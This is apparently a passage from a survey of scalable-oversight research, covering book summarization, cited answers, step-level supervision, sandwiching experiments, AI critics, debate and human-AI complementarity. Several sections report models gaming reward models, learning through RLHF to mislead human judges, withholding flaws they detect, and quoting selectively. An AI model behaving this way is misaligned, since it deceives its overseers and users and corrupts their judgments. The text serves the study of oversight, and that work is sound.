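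The training then followed the 2020 recipe, with one change to address the labelers' preference for long summaries. The team told labelers to judge how well a summary used its length, and after that, length had no significant effect on the ratings.

Each summary received its own reward, and rewards did not pass between parts of the tree. If a bottom-level summary left out the murder weapon and the final summary made no sense as a result, only the final summary scored badly. This made credit assignment easy, since each reward covered at most a few hundred tokens. But the model had no incentive to keep a detail in a bottom-level summary just because it would matter for a summary at the top.

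### How good the book summaries were

For the final test, Wu and colleagues used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, which GPT-3 had not seen in training. Two labelers read each book in full, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. They agreed on which of two model summaries was better almost 80% of the time, somewhat more often than labelers had agreed on summaries of Reddit posts.

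The best model, with 175 billion parameters, got a 6 for just over 5% of its summaries and a 5 for just over 15%. Human summaries sometimes got those scores too, but the model's average was far below theirs. Many of its summaries read like lists of events. It mixed up characters, and one summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned that he had been president. Still, at this size, reinforcement learning on comparisons clearly beat imitation of human-written summaries.

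That result alone doesn't answer a question from 2020, whether comparisons improve a model more than the same amount of human effort spent on good examples. The team could test this because the same labelers produced both. On passages from the opening of a book, a 6-billion-parameter model trained on 10,000 written summaries and 10,000 comparisons did significantly better than one trained on 20,000 written summaries. It also needed less labeling, about 1,400 hours against 2,200. A comparison took about 1.8 minutes and a written summary 6.5, because a labeler who has read a passage once can compare several pairs. With only 5,000 of each, comparisons had no clear advantage, so they seem to become more useful than extra examples once the model already writes decent summaries.

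Labels from the upper levels of the tree helped much less than one would expect. Wu and colleagues trained first on the opening passages of books, then added the one summary that combines them, and only later sampled from the whole tree. Models trained only on that first part of the tree did about as well on full books as models trained on all of it, and the last whole-tree model was noticeably worse than the one before. They could not explain the drop and did not rule out a bug. Labelers agreed with one another less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent, so muddled text from the lower levels leads to noisier labels at the next level.

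### Errors that the labels could not catch

In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the heroine for her hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance. The model saw only the passage and wrote that he had asked for "her hand in marriage". A labeler who sees the same passage has no reason to mark this down and may prefer it to a vaguer summary. At the next level, the mistaken marriage proposal is part of the input, so a summary that repeats it counts as accurate under the labelers' rule.

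Omissions accumulate in the same way. If each level keeps 90% of the key facts in its input, which most labelers would consider good work, 73% of the facts remain after three levels and 66% after the fourth, which most books needed. This fits Wu and colleagues' observation that summaries of full books scored well below the summaries at any individual level.

Some information is lost because it never looks important in any one place. A mystery novel may mention a detail in chapter 2 that matters only in chapter 30. Resentment between two characters may grow through dozens of remarks, each too minor for a chapter summary, until it is the main theme of the book. No way of splitting the text into consecutive pieces would solve this. The theoretical proposals assume that someone can judge the parts without seeing the whole, and that is often untrue of fiction.

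The researchers would have preferred to let labelers and the model consult the original text whenever the summaries were confusing, but GPT-3's short context window was a major obstacle. Current models can take in most novels in one pass, so they no longer need the tree to write a summary. But a human judge still needs 12 hours to read the book, and would need something like the tree to judge the summary quickly.

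### Answers with their sources attached

When labelers struggle to judge answers to factual questions, it is usually because they don't know the facts. Someone comparing two explanations of inflation may not know which is correct, and finding out could take an afternoon. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) made the model supply the evidence. They gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser that let it search, follow links, scroll, and quote passages. After at most 100 of these actions, it wrote a paragraph-length answer from its quotations, which appeared next to the answer as references. Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

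The labelers had to decide whether a reliable reference or common knowledge supported a claim, not whether the claim was true. Support is much easier to judge, and different people are more likely to agree on it. Labelers agreed with one another 73% of the time, about as often as on Reddit summaries, although the material was much harder.

Each comparison still took about ten minutes, and the labelers were contractors, mostly university graduates. The full procedure asked them to rate the trustworthiness of each source, mark how well the references supported the claims in both answers, and then choose between the answers, though most of the intermediate markings were usually optional. Training used only the final choice. Nakano and colleagues also tried using the markings, but could not significantly improve the reward model with them.

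The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. Labelers preferred these answers 56% of the time to answers written by the people who had demonstrated how to use the browser. Imitation alone would not be expected to exceed 50%. After the team removed the references, new contractors with minimal instructions preferred WebGPT's answers to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. Picking the best of 64 answers worked better than reinforcement learning. People preferred its results to those of plain imitation 68% of the time, compared with 58% for the reinforcement-learning policy. Both methods used the same reward model, and the team suspected that reinforcement learning over-optimized it more easily.

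*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz et al., 2022) describes DeepMind's GopherCite, whose answers were checked partly by a program and partly by human raters. The program ensured that every quotation matched its source word for word, so the model could not invent one. The raters then judged whether the answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation was enough to establish it. For example, when asked where the ancestors of the domestic goat came from, GopherCite answered "western Asia" and quoted a sentence about the wild bezoar ibex that gave this origin, so a rater could check the answer in seconds.

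Raters judged GopherCite's answers both plausible and supported for 80% of a set of simple factual questions, close to the 84% for reference answers with human-selected evidence. For questions that called for an explanation, the figure was 67%. The reward model was also useful for choosing which questions to decline. When GopherCite replied "I don't know" to the 30% of questions where the reward model scored its best answer lowest, the figures for the rest rose to about 90% and 80%. The tests had only 115 and 121 questions, so each percentage is uncertain by six or seven points.

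### Supported but false

Menick and colleagues also tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to invite common misconceptions. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page reporting the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it said that they burn them, and quoted a plot summary of *Fahrenheit 451*. Raters marked both answers as plausible and supported. Across the whole set, they marked 59% of answers as plausible and supported, but only 22% as true and informative when judging them against a list of correct and incorrect answers.

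The raters' comments suggest they knew that claims such as "Red Bull makes people grow wings" were not literally true. The format favored the false answer because answers needed a supporting quotation. Nobody publishes a page stating that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so a truthful model has nothing to quote. Claims that something has never existed have the same problem, since a single short quotation cannot show, for example, that no American president was ever an AI researcher.

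WebGPT did better on the same set, with 54% of its answers both true and informative. Its labelers had instructions to prefer trustworthy sources, while GopherCite used whatever the search engine returned. This may explain part of the difference, but the two systems differed in too many other ways to be sure. WebGPT also made mistakes. For example, when asked whether a wish made about a dream will come true, it answered that the power of thought could make it happen and cited an unreliable website.

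Selective quotation is harder to catch because even a careful judge cannot see it in the answer. Suppose nine of ten studies find that a supplement has no effect. An answer that quotes the tenth has a real source, an exact quotation and a claim that follows from it. The labeler would have to search for the other nine studies, which is the kind of work the references were meant to make unnecessary. Nakano and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure rewards a model for choosing references that labelers will find convincing, even if those references don't represent the evidence fairly. They saw early signs of this in WebGPT, which tended to accept whatever a question assumed. Citations also make an answer look more authoritative, so users may check it less.

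Both teams suggested adding an opponent that searches for evidence against the answer, as in debate. In the supplement example, the opponent would quote the nine studies. The labeler could then compare two sets of quotations without doing any research, if the opponent found the studies.

### Judging the steps of a solution

A program can often check the final answer to a math problem, which raises the question of whether to reward only that answer. Outcome supervision does this, while process supervision rewards each step leading to the answer. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared the two at DeepMind in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, using GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems.

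They were concerned about correct answers reached through faulty reasoning. In one problem, Tyrion goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the model has to work out how many masks he uses every two days. A model trained only on final answers correctly replied 12, but its working included the statement that "there are 2 days in a day". A program that checked the answer would find nothing wrong, but a student reading the explanation would learn nonsense.

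The team trained two reward models that scored a solution after every step but learned from different labels. If a five-step solution has a mistake in step 3 that leads to a wrong answer, the outcome reward model's labels mark all five steps as wrong because the answer is wrong. The process reward model's labels mark steps 1 and 2 as correct and the other three as wrong. If a second mistake canceled the first and the answer came out right, the outcome labels would mark every step as correct, but the process labels would not change.

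A program produced the outcome labels. For the process labels, people compared each solution with a reference solution and marked the first major mistake, defined as a step that states something incorrect or that one would have to undo to reach the right answer. After discarding about 20% of the data, mostly because annotators disagreed too often, the team had 1,560 labeled solutions with 9,856 steps.

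The table gives the main results. The model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model selected one. The last column gives the share of problems with a correct final answer in which human raters still found at least one wrong step.

| How the policy learned | What selected the solution | Wrong final answer | Wrong step behind a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
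| Rewards for final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Rewards for final answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then rewards from the outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
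| Imitation, then rewards from the process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Supervising outcomes was nearly as good as supervising steps for getting the right answer, and it needed far fewer labels, a few tokens per problem instead of a few hundred. But rewarding only final answers was clearly the worst choice for getting correct reasoning. The figures in the last column are noisy because the two raters who checked each solution often disagreed about what counted as a mistake. The 12.4% becomes 2.1% if both raters must find a mistake and 22.8% if one is enough. The differences among the bottom four rows are far too small to be meaningful.

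Uesato and colleagues were surprised that the outcome reward model's scores matched the human step labels more often (85%) than the outcome labels it had been trained on (77%). They suspect that noticing a bad step is easier than predicting whether a solution will end correctly, which would require the model to solve the problem internally. In arithmetic, a wrong step seldom leads to the right answer, so correct steps and correct answers usually go together. The researchers therefore warn against generalizing to tasks where a bad step can help produce a good-looking result. For instance, an assistant rewarded for user satisfaction could raise its score by manipulating the user.

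They argue that process supervision should remove that incentive. If a person rewards each action on its merits, an action earns no extra reward for making later ratings more favorable. But the person has to understand each action. Someone who knows nothing about chip design can reward a computer chip for low power consumption, but judging every decision in its layout takes an expert. So process supervision helps when the work is long but each step is easy to understand, and it does little when the judge cannot follow the steps.

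### What became of step labels

In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used step labels on harder competition problems. *PRO-Step* (2026) credits them with first showing that checking each step improves mathematical reasoning. Later papers, such as *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), commonly cite them together with Uesato's team for the claim that step labels produce a more reliable reward model than outcome labels. In the DeepMind study by Uesato's team, the difference was well within the raters' disagreement, so the claim rests mainly on the OpenAI study.

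The two results are compatible. Uesato's outcome reward model learned from 96 sampled solutions to each of about 7,100 problems, which gave it about 680,000 labeled solutions without any human labeling. The process reward model started from that model's weights and added only the 1,560 solutions that people had checked, so it had little chance to outperform the outcome model. Harder problems also make outcome labels less informative. If a 20-step solution goes wrong at step 19, its outcome labels mark 18 good steps as bad.

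Researchers soon looked for ways to get step labels without people. The common method has a model finish a partial solution many times and counts how often it reaches the right answer. If 12 of 16 attempts succeed from the end of step 2 and only one succeeds from the end of step 3, step 3 is probably wrong. This method produces step labels from an answer key, but it can miss a wrong step if the model tends to recover from it. *STRIDE* (2026) trains a verifier to turn the final result into written comments on every step. Other teams have used formal proof tools to produce step labels.

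According to *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025), existing process reward models, which are trained to judge each step of a solution, typically failed on problems harder than the two standard sets. They also did worse than general language models prompted to criticize each step. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) distinguishes three ways that step-checking models fail. They can accept a flawed solution, reject a sound one, or notice an error but blame the wrong step. In training, the first failure would reward bad reasoning and the other two would punish good reasoning.

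A policy can also learn to exploit these failures. *VeriGate* (2026) describes policies that raised their scores by exploiting quirks of a process reward model, without reasoning any better, and concludes that such scores should not be the main reward. This is the same kind of over-optimization seen in 2020, but applied to individual steps. Developers of reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering, have largely relied on automatic checks of the final answer instead. The flaw that Uesato's team measured remains possible with this training, because the face-mask solution passes the check just as a correct one does.

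Most research on step judges still concerns mathematics and similar formal subjects, where logic determines whether a step is correct. *PRO-Step* extends it to answers built on retrieved documents, training a judge to assess at each step both whether the reasoning is valid and whether the retrieved passage supports it. This combines step labels with the quoted evidence of WebGPT, although a model now does the judging. *BioPRM* (2026) does something similar for laboratory protocols in biology, but also judges the protocol as a whole, because a protocol can fail even if each of its instructions is reasonable. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* proposes replacing the trained judge with a program that checks whether each step produces the kind of output it should. Such checks are much harder to game, but a step can produce the right kind of output and still be wrong.

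### The cost of labels and the lack of an answer key

All four projects got useful training data from paid contractors, and in the three that used comparisons, models trained on them beat models that had only imitated examples. Collecting the data took a lot of labor. At the reported averages, WebGPT's 6,200 demonstrations and 21,500 comparisons took about 5,100 hours, for a system that answered one type of question. OpenAI's book project used about 100,000 labels. Wu and colleagues estimate that in the same time, people could have read and summarized at most 2,000 full books. Even for primary-school mathematics, Uesato and colleagues used only one dataset because it is expensive to recruit people who can evaluate reasoning accurately. None of these studies required people to judge work at the limits of expert knowledge.

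The projects also differed in how far anyone could check the labelers. The mathematics problems had an answer key. For web research, the share of GopherCite's TruthfulQA answers that raters accepted as supported was 37 points higher than the share that were true and informative, a gap the raters' scores alone would not have revealed. For novels, the final measure was the opinion of two readers who had read the whole book.

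The closest thing to an answer key for books was a set of questions about their plots. Wu and colleagues looked at 100 of these questions and found that the model's final summaries clearly answered 10. When they gave the model the question at every level of the tree, so that it could keep the relevant details, the number rose to 29. A summary of a few hundred tokens has to leave some details out, and some of the questions seemed to be about different books. But for many of the others, the answer was in the text and the model could find it when given the question. Without the question, the model dropped the answer at some level of the tree, in summaries that labelers judged without seeing the questions.

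## Experiments in which AI helps people judge

Any test of how well people judge needs an independent check, like the plot questions for the book summaries. The judges must be unable to do the task alone, but someone else must know the right answers. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) developed an experimental design around these requirements, called sandwiching, based on a proposal Cotra made in 2021.

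### Sandwiching

In a sandwiching experiment, the model is better at the task than non-experts but worse than experts. The standard example is medical advice. A language model has been trained on more medical research than any one clinician has read, but also on outdated studies and uninformed social media posts. The experiment tests whether people without medical training can get the model to give only sound advice, without consulting clinicians or the medical literature.

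The non-experts work with the model, using the method the researchers want to test, until they are satisfied with the answers. The experts grade the answers only after that. If the grades are poor, the researchers change the method and start again. They want a method that non-experts can apply correctly the first time, since nobody could grade the answers of a system that outperformed every expert.

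Bowman and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, ran a simplified version. Participants could chat with a model but not retrain it, and published answer keys replaced the experts. Five people answered questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions from high-school to professional level. Another five answered questions from QuALITY, a reading test based on stories of about 5,000 words. A story takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had five minutes per question. Each participant answered 100 questions with a 52-billion-parameter chat assistant and then another 100 without it.

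| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, voting by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

A single person using the model closed about 40% of the gap between the model alone and the experts on both tasks. Participants learned to trust the model on facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Some asked about each answer choice as a separate true-or-false question and cleared the conversation in between, so that earlier replies could not influence later ones. For the stories, they asked for a supporting quotation and checked it against the text.

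They also became too confident. With the assistant, their average confidence on the exam questions rose from 54% to 80%, while their accuracy rose from 57% to 75%. The combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 questions, and 19% of those answers were wrong. Preference training would treat these wrong answers as high-confidence labels.

Two choices in the experiment make the result hard to generalize. The team excluded one participant from each group's results because these two scored 84% and 89% without help, beating the model. Sandwiching requires participants who perform worse than the model, but excluding those who outperform it also hides cases in which the assistant doesn't help. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, so they could find out which tactics worked. They probably learned little this way, since accuracy rose by only 0.7% on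 average between the first and second halves of the assisted questions. But a supervisor with no answer key wouldn't have this feedback when deciding whether a tactic is reliable.

### Critiques of summaries

In a chat, the person has to think of the right questions. A critic, a model that points out flaws in another model's output, spares them this work. The idea depends on the assumption that it is easier to check a flaw someone has pointed out than to find it, which Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) state explicitly in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*.

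The OpenAI team trained a model on human-written examples to summarize one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to criticize such summaries. One summary gave a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, but according to the critique, the setting was a video game. A reader who had missed the reference to Minecraft could confirm this by looking at the end of the story.

Labelers then received summaries of texts about 2,000 to 4,000 tokens long and listed all the flaws they could find. In half the cases they also saw up to eight critiques from the model. The model had written some summaries and people the others. Some of the human writers had deliberately included a flaw that was hard to detect.

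Without help, labelers found something to criticize in 54% of the model's summaries. With help, they did so in 78%, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Labelers could simply have believed whatever the critic alleged, so the deliberate flaws are a better test. Labelers found them 27% of the time without help and 45% with it, plus or minus about five points. The people who had written the misleading summaries judged nearly the same share of criticisms valid in both conditions (73% without help and 71% with it).

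The AI did help, but labelers still missed more than half of the deliberate flaws. The extra criticisms tended to be minor, and many were about omissions. Saunders and colleagues had first tried an experiment in which labelers compared answers, as in preference training, but found it harder to work with.

### Flaws that a model detects but does not state

Saunders and colleagues also trained the same model to say whether a summary had any flaws. To get a graded score, they used the probabilities that the model gave to the two possible replies:

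$$\text{score}=\frac{\Pr[\text{Yes}]}{\Pr[\text{Yes}]+\Pr[\text{No}]}.$$

If the model gives "Yes, there is a flaw" a probability of 0.6 and "No" a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.75. This score is of little use to a judge, who can't tell from it what is wrong. The team therefore compared how well the model could detect flawed answers with how well it could point out the flaws to a person in its critiques.

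Suppose the model's score correctly identifies 80 of 100 flawed summaries, but its critiques make the flaw clear to a reader in only 55. The model then has information about the other 25 that its supervisor doesn't get. If the same model writes the answers, training may reward it for answers with flaws it could have detected. Saunders and colleagues found such a gap, with no clear trend toward it closing in larger models.

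Their other result on model size was more encouraging. Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticize, but their ability to criticize their own summaries improved even faster. The team had trained these models only to imitate human examples, and did not know whether the trend would continue if they used reinforcement learning to train models to write both answers and critiques.

### Bugs inserted on purpose

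Two years later, in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) described CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that OpenAI trained to critique computer code, using human comparisons of critiques. But critiques are also hard to judge, because a contractor may not know whether an obscure complaint about a program is correct, or whether the critique has missed a more serious problem.

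The team therefore had contractors insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written. The contractor described each bug as if reporting it in a code review, then ran an existing critic up to three times to make sure that it missed the bug at least once, although the team did not strictly enforce this rule. The same contractor then ranked several critiques of the altered program. Knowing where one serious bug was made it much easier to tell a useful critique from one that only sounded impressive. Contractors agreed less about critiques of unaltered programs, and critics trained only on rankings of those critiques performed much worse.

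The human reviewers in the comparison were contractors from the group OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent around 50 minutes on each review, but CriticGPT still caught substantially more of the inserted bugs. Other contractors, who did not know who had written each critique, preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time on programs with inserted bugs, and 63% of the time on programs with errors ChatGPT had made by itself. These natural errors are probably the fairer test of everyday use, although they were also easier for people, since a human rater had already noticed each one.

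McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the reviewers' habit of making fewer comments, and then to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries. They do not claim that CriticGPT would beat the best human reviewers.

### Bugs that do not exist

CriticGPT also reported bugs that weren't there, much more often than people did. This can do a lot of harm when most outputs are sound. Suppose 20 of 100 programs have a serious bug, and the critic reports one in 16 of those 20 but also in 20 of the 80 sound programs. A judge who accepted all 36 reports would mark down more good programs than bad ones.

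Longer critiques catch more real bugs and allege more false ones. To control the balance, the team generated 28 candidate critiques for each program and chose the one with the highest value of

$$\text{reward model score}+\lambda\times\text{number of passages criticized}.$$

A larger $\lambda$ favors longer critiques. McAleese and colleagues did not know which value would produce the best training data, because finding out would have required collecting a separate dataset for each one.

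A person can also filter the allegations. In another condition, contractors started from CriticGPT's draft and could delete, edit or add comments, and they deleted many. The resulting reviews were much more thorough than those contractors wrote alone, and about as thorough as CriticGPT's own. They contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's reviews but more than those by contractors alone. For a given level of thoroughness, the teams made fewer false allegations than CriticGPT could at any setting of $\lambda$.

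OpenAI also ran the critic on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called flawless, most of which had nothing to do with code. When the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer and the critique together. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters working without critiques gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem, and the contractors had just read its critique. Still, they suggest that many flawed answers in the training data had been rated flawless.

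### Debates before human judges

Unlike a judge who hears only a critic, a judge in a debate also hears a defense of the answer. Three groups tested debate using human judges and questions from QuALITY, and their results appear to conflict.

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues asked people who knew a story to write one argument for the right answer to a question about it and one for a wrong answer. Judges who had not read the whole story then chose between the two answers. The arguments did not help the judges, but seeing passages of the story that a person had picked out for them did. Adding a round of counterarguments in a follow-up experiment did not help either.

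*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) also used human debaters, but did find a gain. The debaters argued over several rounds and could quote the story, while the judge saw only the quoted parts of it. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after listening to a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer in half the cases.

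*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) replaced the human debaters with language models. Again, only the debaters could read the story. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had no help. Judges also tended to be more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. This is encouraging because training with debate would make the debaters more persuasive.

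Much of the conflict arises because the three teams compared debate with different things. Khan's unaided judges had to choose between two answers about a story they could not read, so they did little better than guessing, and any relevant quotation could help them. Parrish's judges could read the story for a limited time, and adding the arguments did not measurably help them. Michael's team compared debate with an adviser who was often wrong, which tests whether an opponent helps expose falsehoods but not whether debate is better than reading. The debaters' skill and the number of rounds also differed, so the three experiments can't show how much each factor contributed.

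The debaters' main advantage over the judges was access to a text. A quotation can often settle what happens in a story. It helps less if the debater's advantage is better reasoning, because a judge who cannot follow a proof learns little from seeing one line of it. McAleese and colleagues call these story questions a toy setting, though an invaluable one for early research. Researchers have tested debate on other kinds of task mainly with models as judges.

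### Training that makes errors convincing

Human judges in these studies mostly saw outputs from models that had not been trained to win their approval. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) examined the effects of such training. The researchers gave language models ordinary preference training, then asked people to decide within three to ten minutes whether the models' answers were correct. The tasks were QuALITY questions and programming problems with known answers.

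People accepted more of the models' answers after the training, though the answers were correct no more often than before. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on the story questions and 18 on the programming problems. Nobody had asked the models to deceive anyone, but they had learned to exploit the judges' errors, like the robot hand that only seemed to grasp its object.

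To see how this would affect the data, suppose that 60 of every 100 answers are right, before and after training, and that judges accept 90% of the right ones. Suppose also that training raises their acceptance of wrong answers from 30% to 50%.

| Out of 100 answers | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right and accepted | 54 | 54 |
| Wrong and accepted | 12 | 20 |
| Accepted in total | 66 | 74 |
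| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 18% | 27% |

A developer who had only the judges' verdicts would see the success rate rise from 66% to 74% and conclude that the model had improved. But someone relying on an accepted answer would be 1.5 times as likely to be misled.

The people in this experiment worked under a time limit, without a critic or an opposing debater. More time or better tools might have reduced the effect. But time limits are normal in paid labeling, and the experiment shows that a judge's error rate measured before training may be different afterward.

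### When to ask the person and when the model

With critics and debates, the person makes the final decision. Another approach is to let the person decide some cases and the model others. This can work if they make different mistakes, which researchers call complementarity. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 416 paid raters, who made 35,613 judgments on 3,957 items. The items came from eight datasets and included factual claims, possible lies by AI systems, and plans that an AI agent might carry out unsafely.

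Committees of three unaided raters were right on 62.5% of the items, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3%.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Human committee right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| Human committee wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

Shi and colleagues use the table's two disagreement cells to calculate how much there is to gain. Let $A=1$ mean that the model is right, let $\Omega$ be the share of items on which only the people are right, and let $R$ be the share on which only the model is right. A perfect router, which always picks the right answer if either source has it, would reach an accuracy of

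$$O=\Pr(A=1)+\Omega=65.3\%+12.7\%=78.0\%.$$

Its gain over the better of the two sources is $\min\{\Omega,R\}$, here 12.7 percentage points. Pairing people with a model also offered more than pairing two models, because the two models more often failed on the same items. A perfect choice between Sonnet and Google's Gemini would have reached about 75% on the test items, compared with 78% to 79% for a perfect choice between either model and people.

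Actual routers achieved almost none of this gain. Most compared the model's confidence with the raters' confidence, or sent an item to the raters when the model's confidence was low. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human–model pairing, even picking the best router for each combination after seeing the test results gave an average 0.3 percentage points below the better single source.

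Confidence was too weak a guide to which answers were right. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for the right one 73% of the time. The figure was 68% for Gemini's confidence and 64% for the level of agreement among the raters, compared with 50% for guessing. Rescaling the numbers so that 80% confidence meant 80% accuracy did not help much, because it did not make right and wrong answers easier to tell apart.

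### Help that removes useful disagreement

Shi and colleagues also gave raters two kinds of help. In one condition, Sonnet supplied up to three possible answers with reasons, in random order. In the other, Gemini split the task into smaller questions, answered the ones it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. Committee accuracy changed only slightly, from 62.5% to 61.7% with the list of answers and to 64.5% with the smaller questions.

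These averages don't show how much the models' help changed which items people got right. People did better than they had unaided when the model was right and worse when it was wrong. When Sonnet was wrong, unaided committees answered correctly 36.7% of the time, but committees who had seen its list did so only 20.6% of the time. With Gemini's smaller questions, the figure fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

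For an overseer, the second effect matters more. Sonnet was wrong on 34.7% of the items, and the share of all items on which people could correct it fell from 12.7% to about 7.1%. Even a system that always chose the correct answer when either Sonnet or the person had it could then reach only about 72% accuracy, instead of 78%. On detailed plans for unsafe actions, people's accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with the list and to 84.9% with the smaller questions.

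The way people used the help explains part of this. In one dataset of possible lies, when Sonnet's first choice was wrong but another answer on its list was right, only 11% of the people who picked from the list chose the right answer. In a dataset about cultural knowledge, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the smaller questions, so people mainly reviewed its work. This is a problem for task decomposition in general, because people who receive a finished set of partial answers may stop judging them.

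Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons do not establish cause and effect. The two kinds of help also came from different models, and neither assistant could search the web, although the comparison models could on two datasets. On one of those datasets, a set of factual questions, the list of answers lowered committee accuracy by 26 points, perhaps partly because the assistant could not search. The overall pattern still fits the overconfidence that Bowman and colleagues saw in 2022.

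Showing people evidence without a verdict may work better than showing them both. Shi and colleagues report that Jain and colleagues (2026) found that raters relied on the model more appropriately when they received search results and evidence but not its conclusion. Parrish's judges likewise benefited from selected passages but not from arguments. Another proposal is to record people's judgment before showing them advice, which would at least preserve their disagreement.

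### Many small choices before the work begins

A finished product is especially hard to judge when the user never fully specified it. Someone who asks an AI system for "a recipe-sharing platform" leaves hundreds of decisions open and may not recognize which of them went wrong in the result. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) had a model ask about these decisions in advance.

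Their system arranges the project as a tree, with branches such as core functions and user experience, and more specific topics below them. For each topic, it asks the user to choose among options or rank them. For example, a user planning a school website might rank finding information quickly above building the school's image. Users can also reply that they don't care or don't know. The system summarizes the answers, uses them to revise the rest of the tree and moves to the next topic. At the end it writes a requirements document for the website.

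For the main test, the researchers prepared 37 detailed requirements documents, based on real websites, to represent what users wanted. They then measured how many items from each one appeared in the document the system produced. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the writer, the system scored 0.554, compared with 0.359 for an ordinary conversation, which is the 54% improvement reported in the paper's abstract. The gain was smaller with other writers or other comparisons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.618 with the tree, 0.565 after a conversation and 0.597 when Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, wrote the document without asking anything.

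In that test, the language model DeepSeek-R1 stood in for real users and could see the target document. On a separate set of questions where human annotators had agreed on an answer, it matched them 68% of the time. Such a simulated user also has an advantage over most real users, because it starts with a complete written description of what the user wants.

The study with a real user involved one hired non-expert and ten cases. The documents came closer to the target as this person answered more questions, and the person reported having detailed control. This suggests the method is usable, but a study of one person can't show how users vary. Zhou and colleagues also warn that an early misunderstanding can spread, because each answer shapes the later questions. If the system wrongly concludes at the third question that a shop sells only to businesses, the user may spend the next twenty questions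 choosing among options for the wrong kind of shop.

### From better judgments to better models

Zhou and colleagues then trained the model that asks the questions. In one version, its reward fell each time the user replied "don't care", so it learned to ask about things that mattered to the user. Its average score on the requirements documents rose only from about 0.53 to 0.54. The score reached 0.56 when the reward also included a comparison with the target document, which a developer would not have in practice. The training again used simulated users.

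The studies of critics stopped before this stage. OpenAI used human judgments to train CriticGPT but did not train a coding model on the labels contractors produced with CriticGPT's help. McAleese and colleagues say the ideal experiment would train one coding model on assisted labels and another on unassisted labels, then compare the programs the two models write. This was too expensive, so they assumed that contractors who catch more bugs would produce better training data, and that better data would produce a better model.

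They also give a reason the assumption might fail: a critic can remove some human biases and introduce new, consistent ones. Suppose unaided contractors miss 40% of bugs of every kind. With a critic they miss only 10% of all bugs, but these include every bug that arises when two files interact. CriticGPT's tests would not reveal this problem, because they used short, single programs. The assisted contractors are far better judges on average. But a model trained on their labels never loses reward for bugs between files, while a model trained on the unaided labels loses reward for 60% of them. If those bugs also make a program quicker to write or better-looking, training will favor them, and the model trained on assisted labels could end up with more bugs than the other.

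## Experiments in which a weaker model stands in for the human judge

When a model supplies the labels, researchers can afford the comparison of training runs that McAleese and colleagues could not. They choose a task with known answers, such as competition mathematics, and keep the answers out of training. A simulated judge, usually a weaker model than the policy, scores the policy's outputs, and those scores serve as the reward. The researchers then use the hidden answers to check whether the policy has become better at the task or only better at getting high scores from the judge.

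### Measuring over-optimization

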